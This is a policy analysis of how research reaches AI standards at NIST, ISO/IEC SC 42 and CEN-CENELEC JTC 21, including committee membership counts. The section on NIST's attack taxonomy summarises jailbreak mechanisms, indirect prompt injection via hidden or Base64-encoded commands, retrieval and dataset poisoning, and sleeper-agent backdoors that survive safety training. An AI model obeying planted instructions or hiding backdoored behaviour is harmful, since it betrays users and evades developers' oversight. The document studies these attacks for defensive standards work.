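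One likely target dates from the start of the project. The NIST concept paper of December 2021 gave a "demographically and disciplinarily diverse team" as an example of good governance. Version 1.0 makes a similar recommendation and includes a category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. This material survived several rounds of public comment, but the Action Plan overrode that process for policy reasons, not because of new technical evidence.

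The instruction's effect on environmental text is harder to predict. In April 2022, Berkeley asked NIST to clarify where environmental harm fitted among the framework's examples of harm. NIST added environmental harm in the next draft, and version 1.0 still includes harm to the environment and the planet. The instruction names only climate change, so staff could leave the broader wording alone or cut it to be safe.

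The passage on catastrophic risks is not among the subjects the White House named, but a revision could still alter it, because staff can shorten or reorganise any part of a document they reopen. Researchers who value the passage should ask NIST to keep it, as Berkeley did in September 2022, ideally with recent evidence that it is needed. They need not wait for a formal draft. In 2023, NIST invited emailed comments on the Playbook at any time and planned to review them twice a year.

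NIST originally expected to hold a review with formal public input by 2028, and promised to record changes in a version table. Anyone studying the next edition should compare it with a saved copy of version 1.0 and set aside changes that follow directly from the Action Plan or from the 2026 switch from "AI" to "SI". Otherwise, they may credit a commenter with a change the White House ordered.

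## Tracing research through authors, editors and references

Readers who compare drafts can see that a sentence changed, but they often have to guess whose idea it was. Author lists and references can give more direct evidence, though mostly at NIST, because ISO and European standards have no bylines.

### What names and references prove

An author list identifies people who could write or amend the text, but not which parts they wrote. In the 2025 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, Hamin and colleagues state only that all six contributed equally. Showing that an author's research changed the document still requires finding that research in the text.

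In SC 42 and JTC 21, the editor of a standard maintains the draft, adds the changes the working group agrees on and usually proposes responses to comments. Editors therefore have a lot of influence over the wording, though the group can overrule them. ISO and CEN-CENELEC don't name editors in published standards, so outsiders mostly learn who they are from company websites and CVs.

A reference shows that the drafters knew about a paper and thought it relevant. They may have taken a definition from it, or cited it only after finishing the text. ISO's normative references are documents that users have to follow to comply with the standard, and they are nearly always other standards. Research papers normally go in the bibliography, which users can ignore and still comply.

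A harmonised standard must also have an Annex Z, which, as ETUC explained in December 2025, matches its clauses to the EU law they support. Readers can use it to look up which article of the AI Act a clause supports. No equivalent table shows which research, if any, led the drafters to write the clause.

### Who wrote NIST's attack taxonomy

The taxonomy covers adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. The NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, released a predecessor in 2019, which was still a draft when Oprea and Vassilev replaced it in March 2023. The author list has since grown to include people from a company and from the British and American AI institutes.

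| Edition | NIST | University | Company | Foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, March 2023 | Apostol Vassilev | Alina Oprea, Northeastern | None | None |
| Final, January 2024 | Vassilev | Oprea | Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson, Robust Intelligence | None |
| Final, March 2025 | Vassilev; Maia Hamin, US AI Safety Institute | Oprea | Fordyce and Anderson, Cisco | Xander Davies, UK AI Security Institute |
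| Draft, November 2026 | Vassilev and Hamin | Oprea | Fordyce, ElevenLabs | Davies |

Counting employers in this table would exaggerate how many companies took part. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence between the second and third editions, and NIST reissued Hamin and colleagues' report in April 2025 with updated affiliations. One person, Fordyce, appears under three company names.

Companies also have a commercial reason to join. Robust Intelligence (2024), which sold AI security products, advertised its co-authorship in a post that opened with corporate security chiefs' worries about AI.

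The outside authors' research appears in the 2025 edition. Oprea co-wrote Phantom, an attack that plants one poisoned document in a collection a model consults, so that the model gives the answers the attacker wants. Anderson co-wrote a paper on how attackers could buy web domains that training datasets link to and replace the content. The taxonomy describes both attacks and cites both papers, so these contributions can be traced. Davies co-wrote AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, but it appears only by name in a list of benchmarks.

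NIST may have chosen these people as authors because they had done this work, and if so, it would probably have cited some of it anyway. The author list doesn't show whether NIST cited a paper because its author was on the team or because the paper was well known.

### The attack classes and their sources

For predictive systems such as image classifiers, the taxonomy's main classes are evasion (altering an input to cause a wrong output), poisoning (corrupting the training data or the model) and attacks on privacy. For generative systems, they are poisoning, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes.

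Researchers had studied all of these before NIST classified them. Poisoning goes back at least to attacks on computer-worm detection in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008. When NIST announced the January 2024 edition, Oprea said a poisoning attack might require control of only a few dozen training samples.

Hamin and colleagues count more than 11,354 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024, while their own list has about 450 references, some from before 2021. The drafters had to be selective, so a citation is modest evidence that they found a paper more useful than most.

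The clearest borrowing is in the passage on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety restrictions. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt gave two explanations for why jailbreaks work. One is "competing objectives", in which the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its safety training. The other is "mismatched generalization", in which the request comes in a form, such as a cipher, that the model understands but its safety training did not cover.

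NIST's drafters cite the paper and use both labels to organise their list of manual jailbreaks. They also kept its example of replacing "steal" with "pilfer". Even if they hadn't cited the paper, the shared labels and such an arbitrary example would be strong evidence that they had used it.

The 2025 taxonomy also draws on a result from alignment research. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with hidden backdoors and found that the unwanted behaviour could survive safety training. The taxonomy cites this finding to warn that a company may be unable to detect a flaw that somebody deliberately built into a model it uses.

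Hubinger and colleagues were also concerned that models might learn to deceive their developers without any attacker. NIST's drafters left this out, which is consistent with their decision to exclude failures "outside the context of adversarial use". NIST may use a safety researcher's experiment but leave out the concern that motivated it.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

For the 2025 edition, NIST updated and restructured the section on generative AI. The edition also has an index that gives each type of attack an identification number. NIST has since found an error on the index's first page, so anyone citing an entry should check the corrections first.

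A short section on agents explains that hijacking is more dangerous when a model can use tools, because an attacker may be able to run code or steal data. Hamin and colleagues described security research on agents as still at an early stage and listed AgentHarm and AgentDojo, the second of which tests whether data returned by an outside tool can hijack an agent. Both came out after the January 2024 edition, so research can reach the taxonomy in under a year if it is well timed.

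Commenters supplied some of the references. In the acknowledgements, the drafters call the comments and "suggested references" they received essential to improving the document. They do not say who suggested which references, but the comments are subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act, so a researcher could request them to find out whether a citation began with a comment.

Agents, previously covered in two paragraphs, have since become the main subject. NIST describes the November 2026 draft as focused on attacks on agents and ways to counter them, and the draft has a separate index for these attacks. The abstract does not reflect this change because Hamin and four co-authors reuse the 2025 abstract almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The keywords still include "chatbot" but not "agent".

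To trace new research on agents, a reader should start with the new index and check which papers support each entry. Researchers whose work is missing can suggest a reference for a particular entry until the draft's comment period closes on 18 December.

### From a 2023 paper to NISTAML.015

Indirect prompt injection works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. If a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page in which an attacker has hidden a command, the model may follow the command even though the user never saw it.

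*Not what you've signed up for*, a paper from February 2023, demonstrates many versions of this attack. In one, the researchers hid a prompt in the middle of a full Wikipedia article and tested it on a mock search application that used GPT-4. The prompt led the model to search for a made-up keyword, and the search result contained a second prompt. In another, they wrote the command in Base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary characters, and told the model to decode it. The model decoded the command and followed it.

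NIST included indirect prompt injection in its January 2024 edition, less than a year after the paper. The 2025 edition numbers the attack NISTAML.015 and indexes it under three attacker goals: disrupting a service, corrupting its output and exposing private data.

Hamin and colleagues cite the paper about a dozen times in their section on the attack. They describe the two-stage and Base64 versions under the heading "Injection hiding". The part on disrupting a service cites only this paper and takes all its techniques from it, including giving the model a time-consuming task and forbidding it to use a particular tool.

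This meets all three conditions for a traceable contribution because the paper came first, the taxonomy contains distinctive techniques from it, and the citations connect the two. None of the paper's authors appears on NIST's author lists, so they did not need a seat or an invitation. They had a name for the attack and a set of examples ready when NIST's drafters were extending the taxonomy to language models.

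NIST would probably have covered the problem without this paper. Security researchers were already discussing prompt injection, and the drafters cite a second work alongside the paper when they define the attack. But the entry would have been less detailed and might well have had a different name.

### ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks

SC 42's ISO/IEC 24029 series is harder to trace. It deals with robustness, which roughly means that a system keeps working when its inputs change. Part 1 is an overview, part 2 covers formal methods and part 3 statistical methods.

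**Formal methods** are ways of proving that a property holds for every input in a defined range. For a classifier *f* and an input *x*, a typical property is:

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ that differs from *x* by at most *ε* in each feature

A simple system might approve an application when 3*a* − *b* is above zero. An applicant with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 scores 1. If *a* and *b* may each be wrong by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score is 3 × 0.9 − 2.1 = 0.6, so the decision cannot change. If each may be wrong by up to 0.3, the score can fall to −0.2 and the proof fails. The decision cannot change as long as each error is below 0.25.

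Neural networks have too many steps for this kind of hand calculation. A program called a solver can instead search for an input that would break the property. It can give an exact answer but may take impractically long on a large network. Abstract interpretation, which tracks the range of values each layer could produce, is faster, but the ranges tend to become too wide, so it sometimes fails to prove a property that is true.

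Either way, the proof covers only the changes the user defined. A proof that a vision system tolerates slight noise in each pixel doesn't show that the system will still work if someone knocks the camera sideways.

Statistical methods test a sample of inputs. A tester might make 3,000 random changes to an input and count how often the system's answer changes. If the answer never changes, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate for that kind of change is below about 0.1%. Sampling is practical for systems too large for a proof, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random and may find a rare failure that the sample missed.

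Hamin and colleagues note in the NIST taxonomy that formal methods are so expensive that industries such as avionics use them mainly where regulations require them. They add that current methods need more research before they can handle large models.

Neither part lists its drafters. Numalis, a French company that sells software for checking neural networks, says its chief executive, Arnault Ioualalen, is an editor of the series. Ioualalen had earlier published academic research on abstract interpretation, so he appears to have gone from research to founding a company and then to standards work. Experts in France usually enter standards work through nomination by AFNOR.

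Ioualalen's editorship is good evidence that he contributed to part 2, but weak evidence that his research shaped it. Abstract interpretation dates from the 1970s, and any competent group writing about formal methods would have included it. A firmer link would require part 2 to contain a definition or procedure that first appeared in his papers.

Even less is public about part 3. ETUC reported in December 2025 that countries were voting on the draft, which JTC 21 was also following, but named no editor or contributor.

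Part 1 shows that a standard may take little from the research around it. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) criticise part 1 as highly generic. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances and lists common measures such as accuracy and recall. This content is too general to trace to a single paper. Tamponi and colleagues expect part 3 to add tests and metrics but doubt that one more document can provide enough detail. They also point out that the series covers only neural networks.

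They also found that researchers often use other definitions of robustness, partly because standards are not freely available. They propose asking instead which aspect of performance must stay stable, and against which changes. For a children's video filter, for example, blocking harmful videos may matter more than letting through every harmless one.

If the future European robustness standard made the same distinction, its drafters might have taken it from *Lost in Vagueness* or from the similar, earlier framework by Freiesleben and Grote that Tamponi and colleagues built on. A citation, or the labels "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", would be better evidence that the drafters had used *Lost in Vagueness*.

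### ISO/IEC 42119 and MLCommons

ISO/IEC 42119 is SC 42's series on testing AI. Part 2 covers testing techniques across a system's life, part 3 covers ways to verify that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose, and part 7 covers red-teaming. Part 8 covers the quality of generative systems that respond to prompts, including red-teaming and safety evaluation, and how to build good benchmarks.

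MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, reports that parts 2 and 3 both cite its benchmarks. It said this in a post about its visit to an SC 42 meeting in Sydney, as the two parts were reaching publication. The post does not quote either part or give clause numbers, so the evidence is MLCommons' own word. The claim is probably true, because anyone who buys the standards could expose a false one. To confirm it, a reader would have to find the benchmarks in each part and read the surrounding sentence to see what users are supposed to do.

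According to MLCommons, the benchmarks serve as examples of standardised testing methods. Examples in a standard are not requirements, so a company could follow both parts using other benchmarks, including its own. The citations may still benefit MLCommons by leading testers to it.

MLCommons also reports that it is contributing to part 8 and to ISO/IEC 42003, which gives guidance on using the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. It wants 42003 to treat benchmarking as a regular activity throughout a system's life, not only as a final check. Many testing experts would agree, so finding this advice in 42003 would be weak evidence of MLCommons's influence.

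Part 8 is a better test. AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, sorts hazards into 12 categories and grades systems from "poor" to "excellent". If part 8 had similar categories or grades and cited AILuminate, the contribution would be traceable. A general recommendation to make benchmarks reproducible would not be enough to show that AILuminate had contributed.

MLCommons may be a useful intermediary for a researcher who has a benchmark but no committee seat. Its AI Risk & Reliability group develops methods that it takes into standards work, and members do not need a national body to nominate them. But the researcher relies on someone else to argue for the idea, and the standard may credit MLCommons alone. A dated publication under the researcher's own name would keep the contribution traceable.

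### Does the text depend on the cited work?

Drafters can cite research to make a document look well grounded without using it. One way to check is to imagine the document without the cited work or anything the drafters could have learnt only from it. If a definition, category or requirement would have to change, the research influenced the document.

| Cited work | How the drafters use it | What would change without it |
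|---|---|---|
| *Jailbroken* | To classify manual jailbreaks | The categories, their labels and many examples |
| *Not what you've signed up for* | To describe indirect prompt injection | Most of the techniques for disrupting a service, and perhaps the attack's name |
| *Sleeper Agents* | To support a warning about hidden flaws | The warning would lose its main evidence, but the attack class would stay |
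| AgentHarm | As one item in a list of benchmarks | Only the list |
| MLCommons' benchmarks | As examples, according to MLCommons | Probably no requirement |

The first two clearly pass. Both gave the drafters labels and short examples that fitted easily into a taxonomy, which other researchers could also do. A paper that only reports a high success rate for a new attack is easier to cite in passing.

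The NIST taxonomy is voluntary, so none of its entries is a requirement. The two papers have changed how NIST defines and groups attacks, but they would affect what companies must do only if a law, contract or standard later adopts those definitions. If a company could meet every sentence containing "shall" in an ISO standard while ignoring the cited work, the research may have informed the standard but does not bind anyone who uses it.

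A citation that fails the test can still be useful. In the 2025 taxonomy, NIST's drafters mention a generative AI risk profile by Barrett and colleagues alongside NIST's own. This is the Berkeley group that commented on the AI Risk Management Framework. Removing the citation would not change any of the attack classes, but developers looking for help with risk assessment may follow it.

Text can also depend on work it does not cite, so bibliographies alone can understate influence. NIST used 13 words from Berkeley's 2022 letter in its framework without crediting the group there, and the source can be traced only because the letter was published. SC 42 and JTC 21 keep comment files confidential, so outsiders would usually have no way to find such a contribution.

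## Counting who sits on the European AI committee

JTC 21 keeps its comment files confidential, so people who want to know whose interests shape its standards have counted its members instead. Two counts from 2025 disagree. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) reports that companies and consultancies make up 55% of the members the campaign group could identify. According to the European Commission, the committee's own questionnaire a few months later showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

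### Corporate Europe Observatory's count

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's participants, and the committee's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for one. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It counted people who mentioned the committee on their own profiles and people whom others clearly described as involved, then added a few from sources such as conference pages. It found 143 people and sorted them by the kind of organisation they represented.

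| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the four groups the organisation describes. It presumably includes public officials and staff of national standards bodies.

The 143 names cover at most about 70% of the committee's membership. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, gives the number of registered experts as more than 200. Corporate Europe Observatory said it could not confirm every person's membership, though several of its sources thought the list looked accurate.

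The figures are better evidence that business in general dominates the process than that the largest technology companies do. More than half of the 54 corporate representatives worked for European firms, most of which had one person each. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each, Amazon had two and Google at least one, or about 15 in all. The group's claim that "Big Tech" dominates the process is based mainly on interviews with participants.

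### The committee's own questionnaire

JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched its questionnaire on 14 March 2025. It covered nationality, gender and the interests people represented. According to ETUC, it also covered experience in standards work, time commitments and familiarity with the AI Act.

The results are on CEN-CENELEC's online platform, which only members and a few officials can open. Neither ETUC nor the Commission has published the number of replies, the response rate or the wording of the categories. Respondents presumably classified themselves. The Commission gives a single combined figure for four groups, so the committee could have many independents and very few academics and still match that figure.

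The Commission's account also changed. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants", but noted that it had no official figures. When it cited the questionnaire about a year later, it did not say whether the membership had changed or its earlier impression had been wrong.

There is still some reason to trust the questionnaire. Trade unions and consumer groups lead the task group that ran it. They want more people like themselves on the committee, so they had little to gain from exaggerating how many were already there.

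### How the two counts could both be right

Consultants are the most obvious source of the gap. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with companies because consultants don't have to disclose their clients, who may be technology firms. But someone who advises several clients, or who has left IBM and now works alone, might honestly tick "independent" on a questionnaire. That answer is even more natural because working-group experts serve in a personal capacity.

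If the 29 people in the last row of the table were all public officials or independents, they and the academics and civil society representatives would total 65 of 143, or 45%. Only seven of the 24 consultants would then have to call themselves independent to produce a majority. If none of the 29 counted, there would be no majority even if all 24 consultants called themselves independent, because the total would be 60, or 42%.

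Differences in response rates could have the same effect. Suppose JTC 21 had 200 members, and 110 of them came from companies and consultancies, matching Corporate Europe Observatory's 55%. If 40% of those 110 answered the questionnaire and 60% of the other 90 did, business would account for 44 replies and everyone else for 54. The non-business groups would then make up 55% of respondents even if everyone described themselves accurately. This is plausible because people who care about inclusiveness are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it.

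The LinkedIn sample may have the opposite bias. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume a bias in who reports membership online, but consultants can win clients by advertising their committee work, while civil servants gain little from doing so. The sample also missed some members. If the committee had exactly 200, the business share could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 57 missing members came from business, to just over two-thirds, if all of them did.

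So neither percentage reliably estimates the business share of the whole committee, which could be above or below half. The LinkedIn study is more useful as a minimum count. If the profiles are accurate, JTC 21 had at least 54 company representatives and at least 23 people from academia and think tanks. Those 23 cover every discipline, so probably far fewer of them study AI safety.

### The European Ombudsman's inquiry

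A published list of members' employers would settle most of the uncertainty about who sits on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025, two months after asking the Commission for the experts' affiliations. It wanted the Commission to publish affiliations, minutes and working documents, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. It proposed following the rules for the Commission's expert groups, which advise on policy and legislation.

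Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions about how it monitors the drafting, what confidentiality rules apply and who takes part. In one, she asked how many JTC 21 members represented industry, consultancies, other private entities, public authorities, civil society and academia. She also asked to inspect a list of members' names and affiliations.

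According to a later letter from the Ombudsman, the Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that it could not supply the breakdown because it held no list of affiliations. It offered the questionnaire result instead.

The Commission also rejected the expert-group model, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying this requirement to JTC 21 would exclude companies that provide AI systems, along with their technical knowledge. This is a fair objection to adopting all of that model's rules, but a weak one to disclosure, since a committee can include a company's engineer and still publish who employs them. On disclosure, the Commission wrote only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

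The Commission argued that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that minutes and experts' contributions never do. On this view, the October 2026 citation of EN 18286 strengthened the public's claim to see the standard, but not the record of who argued for what. The Commission also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

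Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. In the summary of her decision, she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to increase civil society's participation. These findings concern the Commission's conduct and do not establish which count of the committee is correct.

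She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open. One is the AI Act standardisation request, which requires CEN and CENELEC to report to the Commission every six months, including on how they have enabled small firms and societal groups to take part. The Commission could ask them to include a breakdown of committee members by employer, with the number of people who answered and a separate line for consultants. That would resolve most of the disagreement without naming anyone.

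### National committees and SC 42

Some national bodies publish their AI committees' membership, which avoids the problems of searching LinkedIn. Corporate Europe Observatory counted members in France, Britain and the Netherlands:

| Country | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| France (AFNOR) | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| Britain (BSI), 89 members | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
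| Netherlands, 52 members | 30 people | Not given | Fewer than the number of Philips branches |

The French and British academic shares are close to the 16% in the JTC 21 sample, so that part of the LinkedIn count looks reasonable. Judging by these shares, academics also seem to get seats more easily than civil society groups do. A university safety researcher would be in a minority on either committee, but not unusual.

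No comparable count exists for SC 42. The closest figures Corporate Europe Observatory found come from a 2004 study of ISO standards in general, done more than a decade before SC 42 was created. In that study, industry and consultants together made up half of the participants, academics and researchers less than a tenth, and non-governmental organisations 3%. People who had worked in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that SC 42 was much less diverse than JTC 21 and made up almost entirely of large technology companies.

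More is public about who holds office in SC 42. When Corporate Europe Observatory published its study, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired the committee, and several working-group convenors came from companies, including Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA. JTC 21's public project list named editors for seven ISO/IEC standards, and six of those editors represented companies. Seven is a small sample, but editors have a lot of say, so these names are better evidence of influence than a headcount would be.

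### Seats, activity and wording

Membership figures show who can join the committee and how evenly interests are represented there. They count every member equally, although participation varies enormously. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there kept track of the work and at most five wrote standards. If JTC 21 is similar, both counts are consistent with a few persistent researchers contributing more text than dozens of registered company employees, or with nearly all the writers coming from companies.

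Counting people can also hide coordination, because a multinational with offices in several countries can place staff in several national delegations. One expert recalled hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that they all had the same line manager. Counting by employer rather than by country would show this connection.

In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, legal scholars Yeung and Shaw argue that money matters as well as numbers, because well-resourced companies can influence standards in ways that serve their commercial interests. For politically contested digital products, they would prefer "common specifications", technical rules under the Commission's control. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no current plans to write any for the AI Act,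 though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Yeung and Shaw explain how companies could shape a standard, but we would need evidence about a particular text to show that they did.

An expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies had pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard. They seemed well placed to succeed, because a Microsoft employee had edited 42001 in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the quality management standard. The dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year, and JTC 21 then wrote EN 18286 instead.

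The Commission's view that 42001 did not fit the AI Act probably mattered more than the number of people on each side. If seats alone had decided the outcome, a committee with a business majority might well have adopted the standard. This suggests that a researcher's argument about what the law requires can succeed in JTC 21 even without many allies.

The companies may still have got part of what they wanted. According to the same expert, JTC 21 agreed to go through 42001 line by line and follow it wherever the Act allowed, so some of 42001's content may survive in EN 18286. Anyone who buys both standards can look for matching passages, which would show that a clause came from SC 42 but not which of its experts wrote it.

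## Reports from researchers and nonprofits who took part

Participants can describe what they do on a committee, which headcounts cannot show. However, JTC 21's confidentiality rules limit what they may reveal, and many of them write for funders or supporters who hope for good news.

Participants' reports bear on a disagreement about how safety researchers should spend their time. One view is that people get their wording into standards by taking part steadily in drafting groups. *Supporting global coordination in AI development*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made an early case for this approach, urging readers with relevant expertise to take part because the leading AI labs were largely absent from standards work.

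The other view is that publishing material for drafters to reuse achieves more per hour of work. A commenter on *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety* (TAI stands for transformative AI) was working with NIST on a master's dissertation and expected the agency to rely heavily on well-researched best practice because it was short of resources.

### SaferAI in JTC 21 and SC 42

SaferAI is a French nonprofit, founded in 2023, that studies how to measure and manage AI risks. According to ETUC, SaferAI representatives attended JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 as part of their national delegations. ETUC does not say which countries nominated them.

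James Gealy leads SaferAI's standards work. He previously spent fifteen years as an engineer testing and operating spacecraft, which gave him experience with the risk and quality procedures these committees write about. AI Standards Hub's speaker biography, *James Gealy*, lists him as co-leader of the European risk management project, prEN 18228, and editor of ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, SC 42's document on benchmarking and red-teaming large language models. Z/Yen's podcast page, *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (May 2026), also lists him as leader of a preliminary SC 42 project on the safety of AI models, systems and applications.

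Gealy or SaferAI probably supplied both biographies, but a committee post is much harder to invent than a claim of influence, because dozens of colleagues would know if it were false. Adam Leon Smith, one of the podcast's hosts, writes about JTC 21's standards.

The posts are good evidence that a safety organisation has had a central role in drafting in both committees, but they do not show which sentences, if any, SaferAI wrote or changed. Editors have to record what the group agrees, so Gealy may have spent part of his time maintaining text he would not have chosen.

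The SC 42 posts may be more useful for frontier safety than the European one. JTC 21's standard covers high-risk applications, while TS 42119-8 deals directly with testing advanced language models. TS 42119-8 also skips the enquiry stage because it is a technical specification, so the working group and its editor make more of the decisions. MLCommons is contributing to the same document, so a passage on benchmarks could come from either organisation.

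SaferAI's funding page on Manifund, a platform where grantmakers explain their decisions, is less flattering than the biographies. Adam Gleave, who gave the group about a quarter of his total Manifund budget, thought it had quickly become a reputable source on AI risk management and standards, but worried that its inexperienced leaders had taken on too many kinds of project. Few participants put the chance of failure in writing, but SaferAI's funder warned on the page, while the work was still going on, that many of the group's initiatives could fail even if it did them well, because AI companies lobby against safety standards proposed by civil society.

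### The risk catalogue in prEN 18228

The risk management draft was originally going to include a catalogue of risks as an annex. A catalogue can prompt a company to consider problems it would otherwise miss, such as test questions that leaked into a model's training data. It is also an obvious place for safety researchers to contribute, since they can add an entry without redesigning the standard.

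| Date | Main text | Risk catalogue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | National bodies ballot the committee draft | One of the group's two main tasks | ETUC, June 2025 |
| September 2025 | The group starts to resolve more than 1,300 comments | Becomes a separate document | ETUC, September 2025 |
| Late 2025 | The group reviews more than 400 reconsideration requests | Earlier contributions are on hold, with work to start in 2026 | ETUC, December 2025 |
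| December 2025 | The group finishes the draft for the Commission | No news | ETUC, February 2026 |
| May 2026 | Public enquiry opens | A short annex of examples remains | CEN-CENELEC |
| July 2026 | Still in development | A "check list" on AI risks is in development | Portail Qualité |

The drafters set the contributions aside to finish the main standard sooner. ETUC gives no other reason, so there is no sign that the group judged the material to be poor.

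It is not publicly known whether safety researchers wrote any of this material. ETUC's newsletters don't list contributors. SaferAI may well have supplied some of it, given Gealy's position, but the working group also includes companies, small-business representatives and trade unionists, all of whom had reasons to add risks to the list.

What happened to the contributions is nearly as unclear. Some catalogue entries may be in Annex A of the enquiry draft, which gives examples of hazards and the harms they can lead to in at most five pages. The "check list" in the July programme could be the catalogue under another name, or an older project on a similar subject. The check list is a technical report, so even if it includes every contribution, companies will not have to follow it and it cannot give them a presumption of conformity.

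Much work remains after the first round of comments. The 400 reconsideration requests mean that experts disputed at most roughly three in ten of the editors' proposed answers, and probably fewer, because several experts may have challenged the same answer. At five minutes each, 1,300 comments would take 108 hours to discuss, and 400 requests another 33. Someone who sent in one good comment and then stopped attending would have missed the discussion in which the group could reverse its answer.

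ETUC does not report how many requests succeeded or who made them, but it says the group reviewed the standard's scope. Its February newsletter described a draft that covered possible effects on "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large". The scope that CEN-CENELEC published in May covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and no longer mentions society at large. The introduction adds damage to property, the environment and critical infrastructure, but only where the damage can affect people's health, safety or rights.

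This could matter to researchers who study society-wide harm, since a drafter can now reject a proposed risk as out of scope. However, the newsletter is a summary, and its wording may be broader than the draft's. The AI Act also refers to health, safety and fundamental rights, so legal advice is a more likely cause of the change than lobbying.

The free preview of the enquiry draft includes the first 33 definitions. Of these, 13 come from the AI Act, 16 come from existing standards, and four have no stated source. None cites a research paper. Definitions are usually the most conservative part of a standard, so research may have had more effect on the clauses about testing, which are behind the paywall.

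The draft tells providers to take account of the "state of the art", but the drafters added a note to the definition that this need not include the latest research if it is still experimental or technically immature. A provider could use the note to justify ignoring a new evaluation method. Researchers therefore have one more reason to have other teams try a method before offering it to JTC 21.

### The AI Standards Lab's reusable catalogue

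Unlike SaferAI, the AI Standards Lab wrote text for other people to bring to committees. Its catalogue, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, lists things that can cause harm in general-purpose AI systems and ways to deal with them, with examples. It was published in October 2024, about seven months before JTC 21's drafters were working on their own catalogue.

The Lab removed two common obstacles to reuse. It avoided wording that belonged to third parties, so drafters could copy an entry without asking permission. It also kept the descriptions independent of any particular law, so the same entry can be used in a European standard, an SC 42 document or a company's internal policy.

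That neutrality makes the catalogue harder to use in JTC 21, which writes requirements to match particular articles of the AI Act. Somebody on the working group would still have to adapt each entry. The catalogue's subject is also a poor fit, because it covers general-purpose systems and the Commission's request is about high-risk ones. An entry on misleading benchmark scores would carry over easily, but one on dangerous abilities in a frontier model might not.

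There is no public sign that JTC 21 used the Lab's catalogue. The Lab may have influenced the drafters without leaving a record, or the drafters may never have opened the catalogue. If CEN and CENELEC publish their own catalogue, anyone could search it for the Lab's phrases, which might answer the question.

Other safety groups publish material in a form that standards experts can use. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's risk management guidance, to the problems of large models. A developer who already follows either document can add the profile's advice without learning a new system.

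The Lab also worked with people closer to the committees. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares international risk management standards with frontier developers' policies for handling severe risks. Contributors to the memo included people from the Lab, SaferAI, MLCommons and the Standards Council of Canada, which represents Canada in ISO. Writing a paper with someone in the standards system is one way for outsiders to make sure it is read there.

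### ETUC and ANEC

ETUC has advantages that most safety groups lack, including automatic access to JTC 21 and EU funding for its standards work. In CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*, it reports contributing actively to the standards on risk management and quality management. But in January 2026 slides for committee officers, published by CEN-CENELEC, it called the system "pay to play" and said that influencing a standard's content is challenging.

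ETUC's explanation is that companies earn a return on the time they spend writing standards because they must comply with them to sell their products. A union or charity gets no such return and needs outside funding. Large companies can also send teams that can divide up the meetings and drafts. ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff to oversee its standards work across all fields.

ETUC told the people who run the committees that it struggles to change texts. This deserves more weight than the usual statement that an organisation "contributed", because ETUC had little to gain from saying it, except perhaps a case for more funding. If ETUC finds this hard with guaranteed access, an unfunded safety researcher should expect to find it harder.

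ANEC has no vote, and has tried to make up for this by training people who can influence votes. In February 2025 it set up an AI taskforce of nine consumer professionals from eight countries, with money from the European AI & Society Fund. ETUC reported that the plan was to prepare them to join national mirror committees and help write comments for use in each country. ANEC says the taskforce is meant to strengthen civil society's capacity in AI standardisation.

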